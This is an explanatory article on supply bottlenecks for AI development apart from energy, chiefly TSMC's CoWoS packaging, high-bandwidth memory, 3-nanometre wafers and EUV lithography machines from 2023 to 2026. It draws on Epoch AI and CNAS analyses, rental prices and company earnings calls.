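# Bottlenecks to AI Development Other Than Energy: Chips, Memory, Data, Skilled Labour, Capital and Public Consent

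## What AI development needs and how a bottleneck is identified

AI development means building artificial intelligence models and putting them into use. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT need specialised chips, fast memory, buildings with electricity and cooling, huge amounts of text and other data, skilled people, a great deal of money, and the consent of governments and neighbours. Public discussion has focused mostly on electricity, but a shortage of any other input can hold the industry back just as much, and several such shortages did between 2023 and December 2026. People call such an input a bottleneck, though they often use the word loosely for anything scarce or expensive. Its stricter meaning makes it possible to tell which shortage matters at a given moment and which ones do not matter yet.

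### From training to use

A model has two main stages, training and inference. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. During inference, the trained model answers requests for as long as people use it.

Training Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, took about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), for example. That estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, from the American designer Nvidia. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Meta used, so the whole cluster could have done about 10²⁶ in 72 days at full speed. Meta got roughly 40% of that because accelerators are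 idle much of the time, until data arrives from memory or from other accelerators.

Each H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 including its share of networking, cooling and other equipment. The cluster therefore needed 27 megawatts, about the average consumption of 23,000 American households. At Epoch AI's price of around $30,000 per chip, the accelerators alone cost about $480 million. The largest known training sets of the time held about 15 trillion tokens, which are units of text somewhat shorter than words. Researchers had to design the model, and engineers had to keep the cluster running. The developer also needed a building permit, permission to connect to the grid (the average queue for new American power plants had reached five years) and some legal basis for copying the text.

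Using a trained model takes the same accelerators and power as training it, but depends more on memory, because the speed of an answer depends on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this point. Training and use compete for accelerators, because one that is serving customers is not training the next model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations were about dividing up its computing power. Money was not obviously scarce, since Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, most of it for AI.

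### Making an accelerator

An accelerator is several pieces of silicon in one package, so "chip" is a slightly misleading word for it. The pieces that do the calculating are called logic dies. A manufacturer, nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC for the most advanced designs, prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon disc called a wafer, layer by layer, and then cuts the wafer into separate dies. This happens in a cleanroom, where the air has to be purer than in an operating theatre because one speck of dust can ruin a die.

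The memory comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The last big step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies and the memory stacks on a common base so that data can pass between them quickly. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is used in nearly every major AI accelerator.

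An advanced logic wafer spends roughly three to five months in the factory, memory wafers go through a similar process in parallel, and packaging and testing add some weeks. A manufacturer with idle machines could therefore meet a rise in orders within about half a year. A manufacturer with no idle machines needs a new factory, which CNAS estimates takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Most chip supply problems come from the gap between those two timescales.

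### The binding constraint

Suppose that each unit of output needs fixed amounts of several inputs. If x is the available quantity of an input and a is the quantity that one unit of output requires, then

**output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)**

where "min" means the smallest number in the brackets. The input with the smallest ratio is the binding constraint. More of it raises output; more of anything else adds nothing.

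In a hypothetical industry, every working accelerator needs two logic dies, eight memory stacks, one slot on a packaging line and two kilowatts of power in a finished building. The supplies in a given year are as follows.

| Input | Needed per accelerator | Supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 240,000 | 120,000 accelerators |
| Memory stacks | 8 | 640,000 | 80,000 accelerators |
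| Packaging slots | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 accelerators |
| Power | 2 kW | 300,000 kW | 150,000 accelerators |

The industry can put only 80,000 accelerators to work because it has no memory for more. Doubling the power supply would be a vast and expensive project, and it would leave that number unchanged. If memory makers raised their output by half, to 960,000 stacks, there would be enough memory for 120,000 accelerators. But packaging would then limit output to 100,000, so 50% more memory would yield only 25% more accelerators. If packaging capacity then doubled, output would reach 120,000, where memory and logic dies would both run out. Beyond that point, adding only memory or only logic dies would not raise output.

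Real suppliers reason in much this way. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) says that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without wafers would be a waste. It also estimates that moving a quarter of the most advanced smartphone wafers of 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. That figure is a ceiling, it adds, because the accelerators would still need memory and packaging.

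The formula treats each a as fixed, but companies under pressure find ways to lower it or do without the input. They can train for longer on fewer chips, or use less precise arithmetic, which needs less power per operation. Meta said that it would keep some older data centres running for longer because it could not buy servers fast enough. Such adjustments are small over a few months, so the formula is a good approximation over that period, but it is less accurate over several years.

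### Signs of a shortage

Most of the contracts are private, so nobody outside the industry can fill in a table like the one above with real data. Outsiders have to infer the binding constraint from how buyers and sellers behave.

A rising price is the obvious sign of a bottleneck, especially when the product should be getting cheaper. Rent for the H100, a chip from 2023, should fall each year because newer chips do the same work at lower cost. It did fall at first, but *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, almost 40%. (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for Nvidia's type of accelerator.) The firm bases this index on a survey of more than a hundred buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual transactions.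 It also has a commercial interest in the market, because it arranges rentals and sells the fuller data.

Queues and rationing appear when sellers do not, or cannot, raise prices enough to bring demand in line with supply. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its usage limits at peak hours in March 2026. TSMC reportedly refused Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for extra capacity while reserving some for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

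Buyers who fear a long wait for supply pay early. AI developers began agreeing to prepay more than 20% on rental contracts of four years or longer, which had been unusual for such deals. Nvidia has made similar early commitments to its own suppliers on a far larger scale. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). The company's commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

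Each of these signs can mislead. Providers of on-demand rentals usually keep their prices fixed for months, so a shortage raises the share of machines in use before it raises prices. Queues can overstate demand. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, manufacturers expanded to match, and the extra demand then vanished. The price of a finished product also does not show which component is short. Part of the rise in H100 rents in early 2026 came from memory. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in their memory costs, which led some rental companies to postpone new clusters and made existing machines more valuable. The higher rents reflected a real shortage of accelerators, but rents alone did not show which component manufacturers needed to make more of.

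### Why the limit differs between companies and over time

The min-of-inputs formula applies to a company as well as to an industry, and companies have different amounts of each input. A company that signed for chips early and for electricity late will run short of electricity. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. Both could be right, since each was describing its own position. A statement from one chief executive is therefore weak evidence about the industry, though a dozen similar statements from different firms are better evidence.

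The time horizon also matters. Decisions that companies have already made determine almost everything over the next year. The number of advanced wafers produced in 2026 depends on factories that companies chose to build in about 2023, and paying more cannot add another factory in time. Over five years, new factories can open, and gas and solar plants can open sooner because they take under two years to build. High-voltage transmission lines take about ten years. An input that is very scarce next year may therefore be plentiful by 2032, while one that causes little concern today, such as training text or local tolerance for large buildings, may have become the bottleneck.

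### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

The best-known analysis of that longer horizon came from Epoch AI in August 2024. It asked whether the computing used to train the largest models, which had been growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate until 2030. Epoch AI examined four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and what it called the latency wall. It deliberately set aside whether anyone would pay for the necessary cluster, although it estimated the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars.

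Their method was an elaborate version of the min formula. For each limit, they projected the supply in 2030 from published expansion plans and past trends, using probability ranges where the numbers were uncertain. For power and chips, they then estimated that a single developer could get between 10% and 40% of the supply. Finally, they converted each supply into the largest training run it would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months.

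The power calculation shows how much the power needed per unit of computation can change. If the trend continued, a training run would use about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as training Llama 3.1 405B. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a move to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need only about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

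The latency wall is a limit of time, not supply. A model must finish training on one batch of data before it starts the next. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, and each layer takes a minimum time, on the order of a hundred microseconds, however many chips share the work. A bigger model has more layers and needs more batches, so at some size the run can no longer finish in nine months.

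| Limit | Projected for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | minimum time per layer and batch | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the four constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the scale of 2024 models, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would probably limit runs first, followed by chip manufacturing. This order is only a best guess because the ranges for the two overlap heavily.

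At the end of 2026, it is too early to judge Epoch AI's main forecast, which is for 2030, but one of its supporting judgments looks weaker. In 2024 Nvidia's H100s used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines, and Epoch AI thought that packaging and memory were the constraints to watch and that wafers were unlikely to be the main limit. Two years later, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the 2026 output of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, the ones most heavily used for AI, and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI had mentioned that Nvidia might outbid Apple for the most advanced lines and that AI chips might come to dominate them, but it left this possibility out of its main projection.

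### From power to chips

According to CNAS, power for data centres was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and chip manufacturing became the tightest limit in 2026. Executives' statements are part of the evidence. C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told investors in January 2026 that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers, not power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory. Executives who want more factories or higher prices have reason to claim a shortage, but here buyers and sellers agreed that there was one, despite their opposite interests over price.

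CNAS also cites rents, reporting that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years before. That comparison depends on the starting point. Early H100s rented for about $4.70 an hour and then for more than $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, and prices in spring 2026 were far lower. The better evidence is that H100 rents began rising after falling for two years, just as newer and more efficient chips were arriving in quantity. If powered buildings had been the scarce input, their owners would have had good reason to replace older chips with the newest ones, which do more work per watt.

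Later figures suggest the same. In mid-October 2026, actual H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour by one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A month later, Kress said on Nvidia's earnings call that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, as reported in 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

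According to CNAS, too few chip factories were built while power was the bottleneck because the power shortage made demand for chips look weaker than it was. A company that expects to run out of electricity will not order chips that it cannot switch on, and chipmakers use these orders to decide how much to build. When power becomes available, the orders come in, but the factories needed to fill them are still two to four years away. In this way, each shortage hides the next. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Bullwhip*, describes a similar sequence across the parts of a data centre, with shortages of accelerators in 2023, memory and flash storage in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025 and hard disks in 2026.

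The mechanism is plausible, but CNAS does not measure how many orders the power shortage suppressed. At least part of the shortfall also has a simpler explanation. TSMC and the big memory makers together invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, when false orders during the pandemic had just hurt them and the memory makers were losing money. They might well have held back even if every data centre had had enough electricity.

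## The chip-packaging shortage of 2023 to 2025

Advanced packaging was already limiting AI chip production in 2023, according to CNAS. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, and by early 2026 several analysts thought wafers and memory had become tighter constraints. Investment eased the packaging shortage unusually quickly, though packaging never became plentiful.

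### How CoWoS works

A stack of high-bandwidth memory has more than a thousand data lines, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires fine enough and close enough together to connect them. TSMC's solution is to place the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. The process is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is roughly the order of assembly.

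TSMC starts with a fresh silicon wafer, prints the wiring for many interposers on it, and makes copper-filled holes that will carry signals and power through the silicon. Machines place finished logic dies and memory stacks side by side on each interposer and attach them with thousands of tiny solder bumps. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the underside of the wafer until the copper shows, and cuts the wafer into separate units. Each unit then goes onto a substrate, a small board of layered resin and copper whose coarser wiring connects the unit to the server's circuit board.

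That is the original version, CoWoS-S. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100, use CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges inside a resin layer replace the single slab of silicon. This allows larger packages but is harder to manufacture. Epoch AI notes that the yield, meaning the share of packages that work, started lower for CoWoS-L and recovered after TSMC changed a mask in late 2024. By May 2026 CoWoS yields were above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Yield matters because a failed package also wastes its logic dies and memory, which cost far more than the packaging. Epoch AI estimates that components for the four largest designers' AI accelerators cost $52.1 billion in 2025. Packaging accounted for only $8.3 billion of that, or 16%, but a shortage of it could delay the whole accelerator.

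Packaging capacity is a number of wafers a month, so the number of accelerators depends on how many packages fit on each wafer:

**packaging wafers needed = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)**

Chipmakers measure large packages in reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 square millimetres. In October 2026 TSMC was making five-reticle packages in volume and developing versions of nine and fourteen, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's earnings call. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has about 68,000 square millimetres of usable area. On area alone it could hold at most 15 five-reticle packages or 5 fourteen-reticle ones, and fewer in practice because rectangles fit badly into a circle. With a 98% yield, a million accelerators would need about 68,000 wafers at 15 packages per wafer and 204,000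 at 5. Each larger package does more computing, so computing capacity per wafer falls less than the number of packages does. TSMC is also developing a successor, CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels to waste less space at the edges.

### Epoch AI's study of 2025 supply

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI relies on estimates from the industry website SemiWiki and the research firm TrendForce.

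| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |

To find out which component limited accelerator production in 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of logic dies, HBM and packaging went to the four largest designers of AI accelerators: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI starts with the number of accelerators each company sold, which it infers mostly from revenue and estimated prices. It then adds the accelerators that Nvidia and AMD had built or partly built but not yet sold, using the inventories in their accounts. It makes no such adjustment for Google and Amazon, which make accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Finally, it converts the number of accelerators into logic wafers, packaging wafers and dollars of memory, using estimates of die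 sizes, yields, packages per wafer and gigabytes per accelerator.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component with a different method. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre families by estimated wafer prices, then scales the result up because TSMC makes only about 90% of such wafers. For memory, it uses Micron's figures for the size of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it interpolates linearly between the year-end estimates in the table above.

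The comparison has to account for timing, because components are used well before the accelerator ships. Epoch AI assumes that factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment and package them with the memory about 8 weeks before. Accelerators that shipped in 2025 therefore used logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and Epoch AI shifts each supply figure to match.

| Component | Supply available for 2025 accelerators | Four designers' share |
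|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |

Few of the inputs are known exactly, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each uncertain quantity, such as a yield, a wafer price or a time lag, a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A program then picked a value for each at random, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times. The published result is the median, with a range that covers 90% of the runs. The range shows how much the uncertain inputs affect the result, but the simulation cannot correct a mistake in the model's structure, such as a wrong assumption about what a company holds in inventory.

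Epoch AI also built a quarterly version, which gives slightly lower shares of 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. It counts a logic wafer when TSMC ships it, which shortens that lag to about 10 weeks. It also includes accelerators that used scarce packaging and memory but went unsold because of American export rules. Among these were an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

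### What the shares can prove

Packaging and memory appear to have been the limits on production in 2025. To double production, the four designers would have needed about 24% of the advanced logic supply, and they could in principle have outbid phone and computer makers for the extra wafers. But they would also have needed more than 180% of the supply of each of packaging and HBM, which they could not have bought at any price within the year.

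A high share is still weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, especially for HBM. Epoch AI measures packaging against capacity, so a share near 100% means that the lines were nearly full. But it measures HBM against sales, and AI accelerators are the main use for HBM, so their share would be high even if memory makers had idle machines. Better evidence that HBM was scarce is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

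The low share for logic is also an average over two families of process nodes. A designer whose accelerator needs 3-nanometre wafers gets no direct help from spare 5-nanometre ones. The study covers only the parts of an accelerator, so power may still have been the more common limit on AI companies at the time.

The scarcest component was probably packaging until about spring 2025 and memory after that. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC opened new lines, while their share of HBM sales rose to 97% by the last quarter.

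The estimates for the first months of 2025 may be unreliable, because demand exceeded total supply in many runs of the simulation, which is impossible. The remaining 14 to 17% was not necessarily idle, because it includes other companies' chips and errors in the estimates. Epoch AI also cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needed remained in short supply, so spare capacity of one kind did not always relieve a shortage of the other.

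Outside estimates mostly agree with the model. The model's figure for AMD in 2025 is about 55,000 packaging wafers, compared with 52,000 from the bank JP Morgan. The gap is larger for Google, at 81,000 compared with JP Morgan's 96,000, but the bank's figure covers all packaging wafers for Broadcom, Google's chip partner, and may include other customers' chips.

### Why packaging could grow faster than wafer output

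Epoch AI estimates that world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers grew by about 30% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. CoWoS capacity nearly doubled over about the same period.

One reason is that packaging started small. At the end of 2025 factories were producing around 360,000 advanced logic wafers a month, about five times TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so doubling packaging was a much smaller project than doubling logic. Packaging is also less demanding, because the wires on an interposer are far coarser than the features of a logic die and can be printed without the most advanced lithography machines. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). That is still far less than the two to four years needed for a new chip factory.

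TSMC could also outsource packaging, which is much harder to do with its most advanced wafers. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, which specialise in packaging and testing other companies' chips, have both taken on CoWoS work. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s, an improved version of the H100, when it expected permission to sell them in China.

Intel's competing design, EMIB, replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate only where neighbouring dies need dense connections. Chiam and colleagues say that Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB to different degrees for their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. But switching takes planning, because engineers have to design an accelerator for the package it will use.

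### "Tight but easing" in 2026

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and said wafers had become the main limit. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), a research note from the middle of that year, cited TrendForce figures that projected the shortfall in CoWoS supply would shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by December.

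Yet CNAS also mentions a report that a CoWoS bottleneck led outside analysts to cut their forecasts of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. These forecasts do not show that Google lost a million finished chips, but a cut of a quarter suggests that packaging was still a constraint.

Both accounts can be true if the shortage fell unevenly. Suppose buyers want 100 units of packaging and TSMC can supply 90. If Nvidia gets everything it ordered, and its order is 59% of the supply (its estimated share in 2025), it takes 53 units. The other buyers want 47 but get 37, so a 10% shortage overall leaves them 21% short. Google's contracts are private, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened, but a modest overall shortage could have produced a cut of about that size.

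TSMC was gloomier than the analysts in the middle of the year. On the July earnings call (TSMC, 2026), an analyst asked chief executive C. C. Wei about competition from the newest version of EMIB. Wei replied that TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and welcomed the alternative because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Extra packaging elsewhere could do that only if at least some customers were short of packaging rather than wafers, even though Wei had named wafers as the bottleneck in January.

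These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because TSMC plans its packaging lines around the wafers it expects to have. Packaging and wafers should therefore run out at about the same time, and a small change in orders can decide which runs out first. The size of the gap is also hard to estimate. Wei said on the same call that customers' forecasts add up to more demand than TSMC believes there is.

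### Packaging in late 2026

CoWoS was still in short supply in the third quarter of 2026, as were TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre wafers (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Outside packagers offered only partial relief, since they were raising their own prices by July (Chen 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*). In late October TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), though it had not confirmed this.

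The shortage persisted even though TSMC seems to have expanded packaging capacity faster than Epoch AI's sources expected. They estimated 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Demand kept absorbing the new capacity, so packaging eased mainly in comparison with wafers and memory, whose supply could not grow as fast.

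The planned doubling may also yield fewer than twice as many accelerators. If the typical package grew from five reticles to nine by 2028, twice as many wafers would hold only about 11% more packages, although each would contain more computing power.

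## TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer shortage of 2026

While TSMC was expanding its packaging lines, demand was outgrowing the supply of wafers to package. The shortage was worst in its 3-nanometre process family, N3, whose main users until then had been phone and PC companies. N3 brought in 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 33% in the third.

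Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, while Epoch AI put its share of advanced logic at 12% in 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI counted only accelerators and measured them against the output of both 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre wafers. The 60% also includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI servers need. The change was still abrupt, because the four largest accelerator designers moved to N3 within about two years.

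### Why the designers moved together

A newer process family fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into each square millimetre and uses less power for the same work. AI accelerator dies are already close to the one-reticle limit, so designers who want more transistors must pack them more densely or join more dies together. Lower power use lets a data centre with a fixed power supply do more computing.

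Chiam and colleagues list the accelerators that had moved or were about to move.

| Designer | Accelerator | Process |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | MI350X | N3 |
| AMD | MI400 | N2 for the computing dies, N3 for the rest |
| Google | TPU v7 | N3E |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3P |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3P |

Google already had its 3-nanometre TPU v7 in production in 2025. Nvidia's Rubin added the most new demand for 3-nanometre wafers, even though Blackwell, which uses an older process, would still outsell it in 2026. Supporting chips also moved to 3-nanometre, including Nvidia's Vera processor and the switches that connect accelerators.

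N3 had been earning revenue since 2023, but most customers waited for N3E, which was cheaper and simpler to make than the first version, N3B. N3B had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. The next family, the 2-nanometre N2, entered volume production only at the end of 2025. According to SemiWiki, N3 had no competition among contract chipmakers. In 2026, a designer who wanted an advanced process with a production record therefore had little choice but N3.

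### Dies per wafer

Phone companies adopted N3 two or three years before most accelerator designers. Die size is a likely reason, because a young process has more defects and these do far more damage to large dies. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

**dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)**

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The main die of Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, and a phone processor measures roughly 100. A 300-millimetre wafer therefore holds about 63 of the first or 640 of the second.

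Some of those dies will have defects. If defects fall at random with an average density D, the share of dies with none is e^(−DS). The hypothetical densities used below are 0.3 defects per square centimetre for a young process and 0.1 for a mature one.

| | Phone processor, 100 mm² | Accelerator die, 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 640 | 63 |
| Without defects, young process | 474 (74%) | 5 (9%) |
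| Without defects, mature process | 579 (90%) | 28 (44%) |

As the process matures, the number of good phone processors rises by about a fifth, while the number of good accelerator dies rises fivefold. A phone company therefore loses little by starting early, but an accelerator designer has a strong reason to wait. Designers who wait for the same process to mature will tend to start using it at about the same time. The table overstates the penalty for large dies, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, which lets them sell many imperfect dies.

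By the same numbers, AI accelerators use much more silicon than phones. A wafer on the mature process yields processors for 579 phones, or enough large dies for 14 accelerators with two dies each.

### Why TSMC had not built more

In early 2025 TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at only about 70% of capacity, according to CNAS. They were full by the end of that year. While it had spare capacity, TSMC had no obvious reason to build another factory for the same process. Expansion was even less likely because the company had historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, as Wei told analysts in April 2026.

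According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, TSMC's total capacity had also historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. CNAS estimates that AI computing production grows more than threefold a year. Production could grow that fast for a while if AI chips took wafers from other products, but not once they were using most of a production line. TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

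The pandemic gave chipmakers a reason to be cautious. Carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a slump. When sales recovered, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers. Carmakers could not finish cars worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked parts costing a few dollars, and the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the car industry lost $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Customers then placed duplicate orders, which left chipmakers with excess capacity and heavy losses.

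Buyers have learned from past shortages to order early and ask for too much, while manufacturers have learned from past gluts to assume that buyers need less than they ask for. Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records that by July the company was checking the buildings and server racks of its customers' data centres to make sure that its chips would not end up in storage. It later sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States.

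This caution was reasonable from TSMC's point of view but costly for AI companies. TSMC pays for any factory capacity it builds and can't fill, while in a shortage it loses some sales and its customers lose the much larger revenue they could have earned with the chips. TSMC will therefore tend to build less than its customers would like, unless they share the risk through prepayments or long contracts.

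Once TSMC was convinced, it still needed time to add capacity. Wei estimated in April that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, so one begun in 2026 would reach full production between 2029 and 2031. The first obstacle was cleanroom space, which TSMC needs before it can install machines. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to be unable to add enough capacity for two years.

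In the meantime TSMC got more out of its existing factories by postponing maintenance, moving some production steps to other sites, and converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. It also planned to close two factories that used older, smaller wafers and reuse the space. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), N3 capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 but still could not meet demand. Converting 5-nanometre machines adds capacity for new accelerators but leaves less for older ones such as Blackwell, which uses a process from the 5-nanometre family.

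### ASML's lithography machines

A finished cleanroom needs machines, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that N3's finest patterns require. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To produce it, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. Mirrors then carry the light through a vacuum to the wafer, because air and glass lenses would absorb it.

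The number of EUV machines limits how many wafers a factory can make. As a rough calculation, suppose a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, which gives about 115,000 exposures a month. If a design has 20 EUV layers, each wafer needs 20 exposures, so one machine can support about 5,800 finished wafers a month, and a factory making 30,000 would need six machines. A simpler version of the process that cut the number of layers from 25 to 20 would let each machine support a quarter more wafers.

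ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025, including orders for older kinds of machine, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026). In October 2026 ASML warned that its planned supply would fall short of customers' needs in 2027 and 2028. Applied Materials, an American company whose machines handle other steps in chipmaking, also had a $15 billion backlog at the end of its 2025 financial year.

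TSMC's account of its suppliers changed within months. In April Wei was "very happy with their support", and in July the company said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. In October it admitted equipment was tight but said it had planned for this with its suppliers. By December, according to HardverFokusz.hu, Wei was telling an audience at a ground-breaking ceremony in Arizona that TSMC could not offer customers a single extra wafer, and blaming the equipment makers.

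The bottleneck may really have moved from cleanrooms to machines over the year, as new buildings neared completion. But Wei had an interest in blaming someone else. Toolmakers plan their own factories around chipmakers' orders, and TSMC had kept its investment low in 2023 and 2024, so the shortage of machines in 2026 may be partly due to late orders.

### Who gets the wafers

TSMC could in theory end the shortage by raising prices until some customers stopped buying. TechNode reported that 3-nanometre wafer prices were expected to rise by about 15% in the second half of 2026. According to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), contract chipmakers were preparing increases of up to 20% for 2027, and some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance.

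Increases of that size would deter few buyers. If a $20,000 wafer went up by 20%, or $4,000, then at the mature-process yields above, a phone processor would cost about $7 more and an accelerator with two large dies about $290 more. That is under 1% of the price of an $800 phone or a $30,000 accelerator. The wafer price would have to rise far more to balance supply and demand. Wei ruled this out in July, saying that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold increase and that TSMC wanted them to trust it. TSMC therefore has to decide how to divide its wafers among customers.

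Wei told analysts in April that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers", but Chiam and colleagues call the company a kingmaker and say that AI customers were getting clear priority in 2026. Each AI chip brings in more revenue, AI has supplied most of TSMC's growth, and the big AI developers have made multi-year commitments. However, TSMC was also reportedly reserving capacity for Apple.

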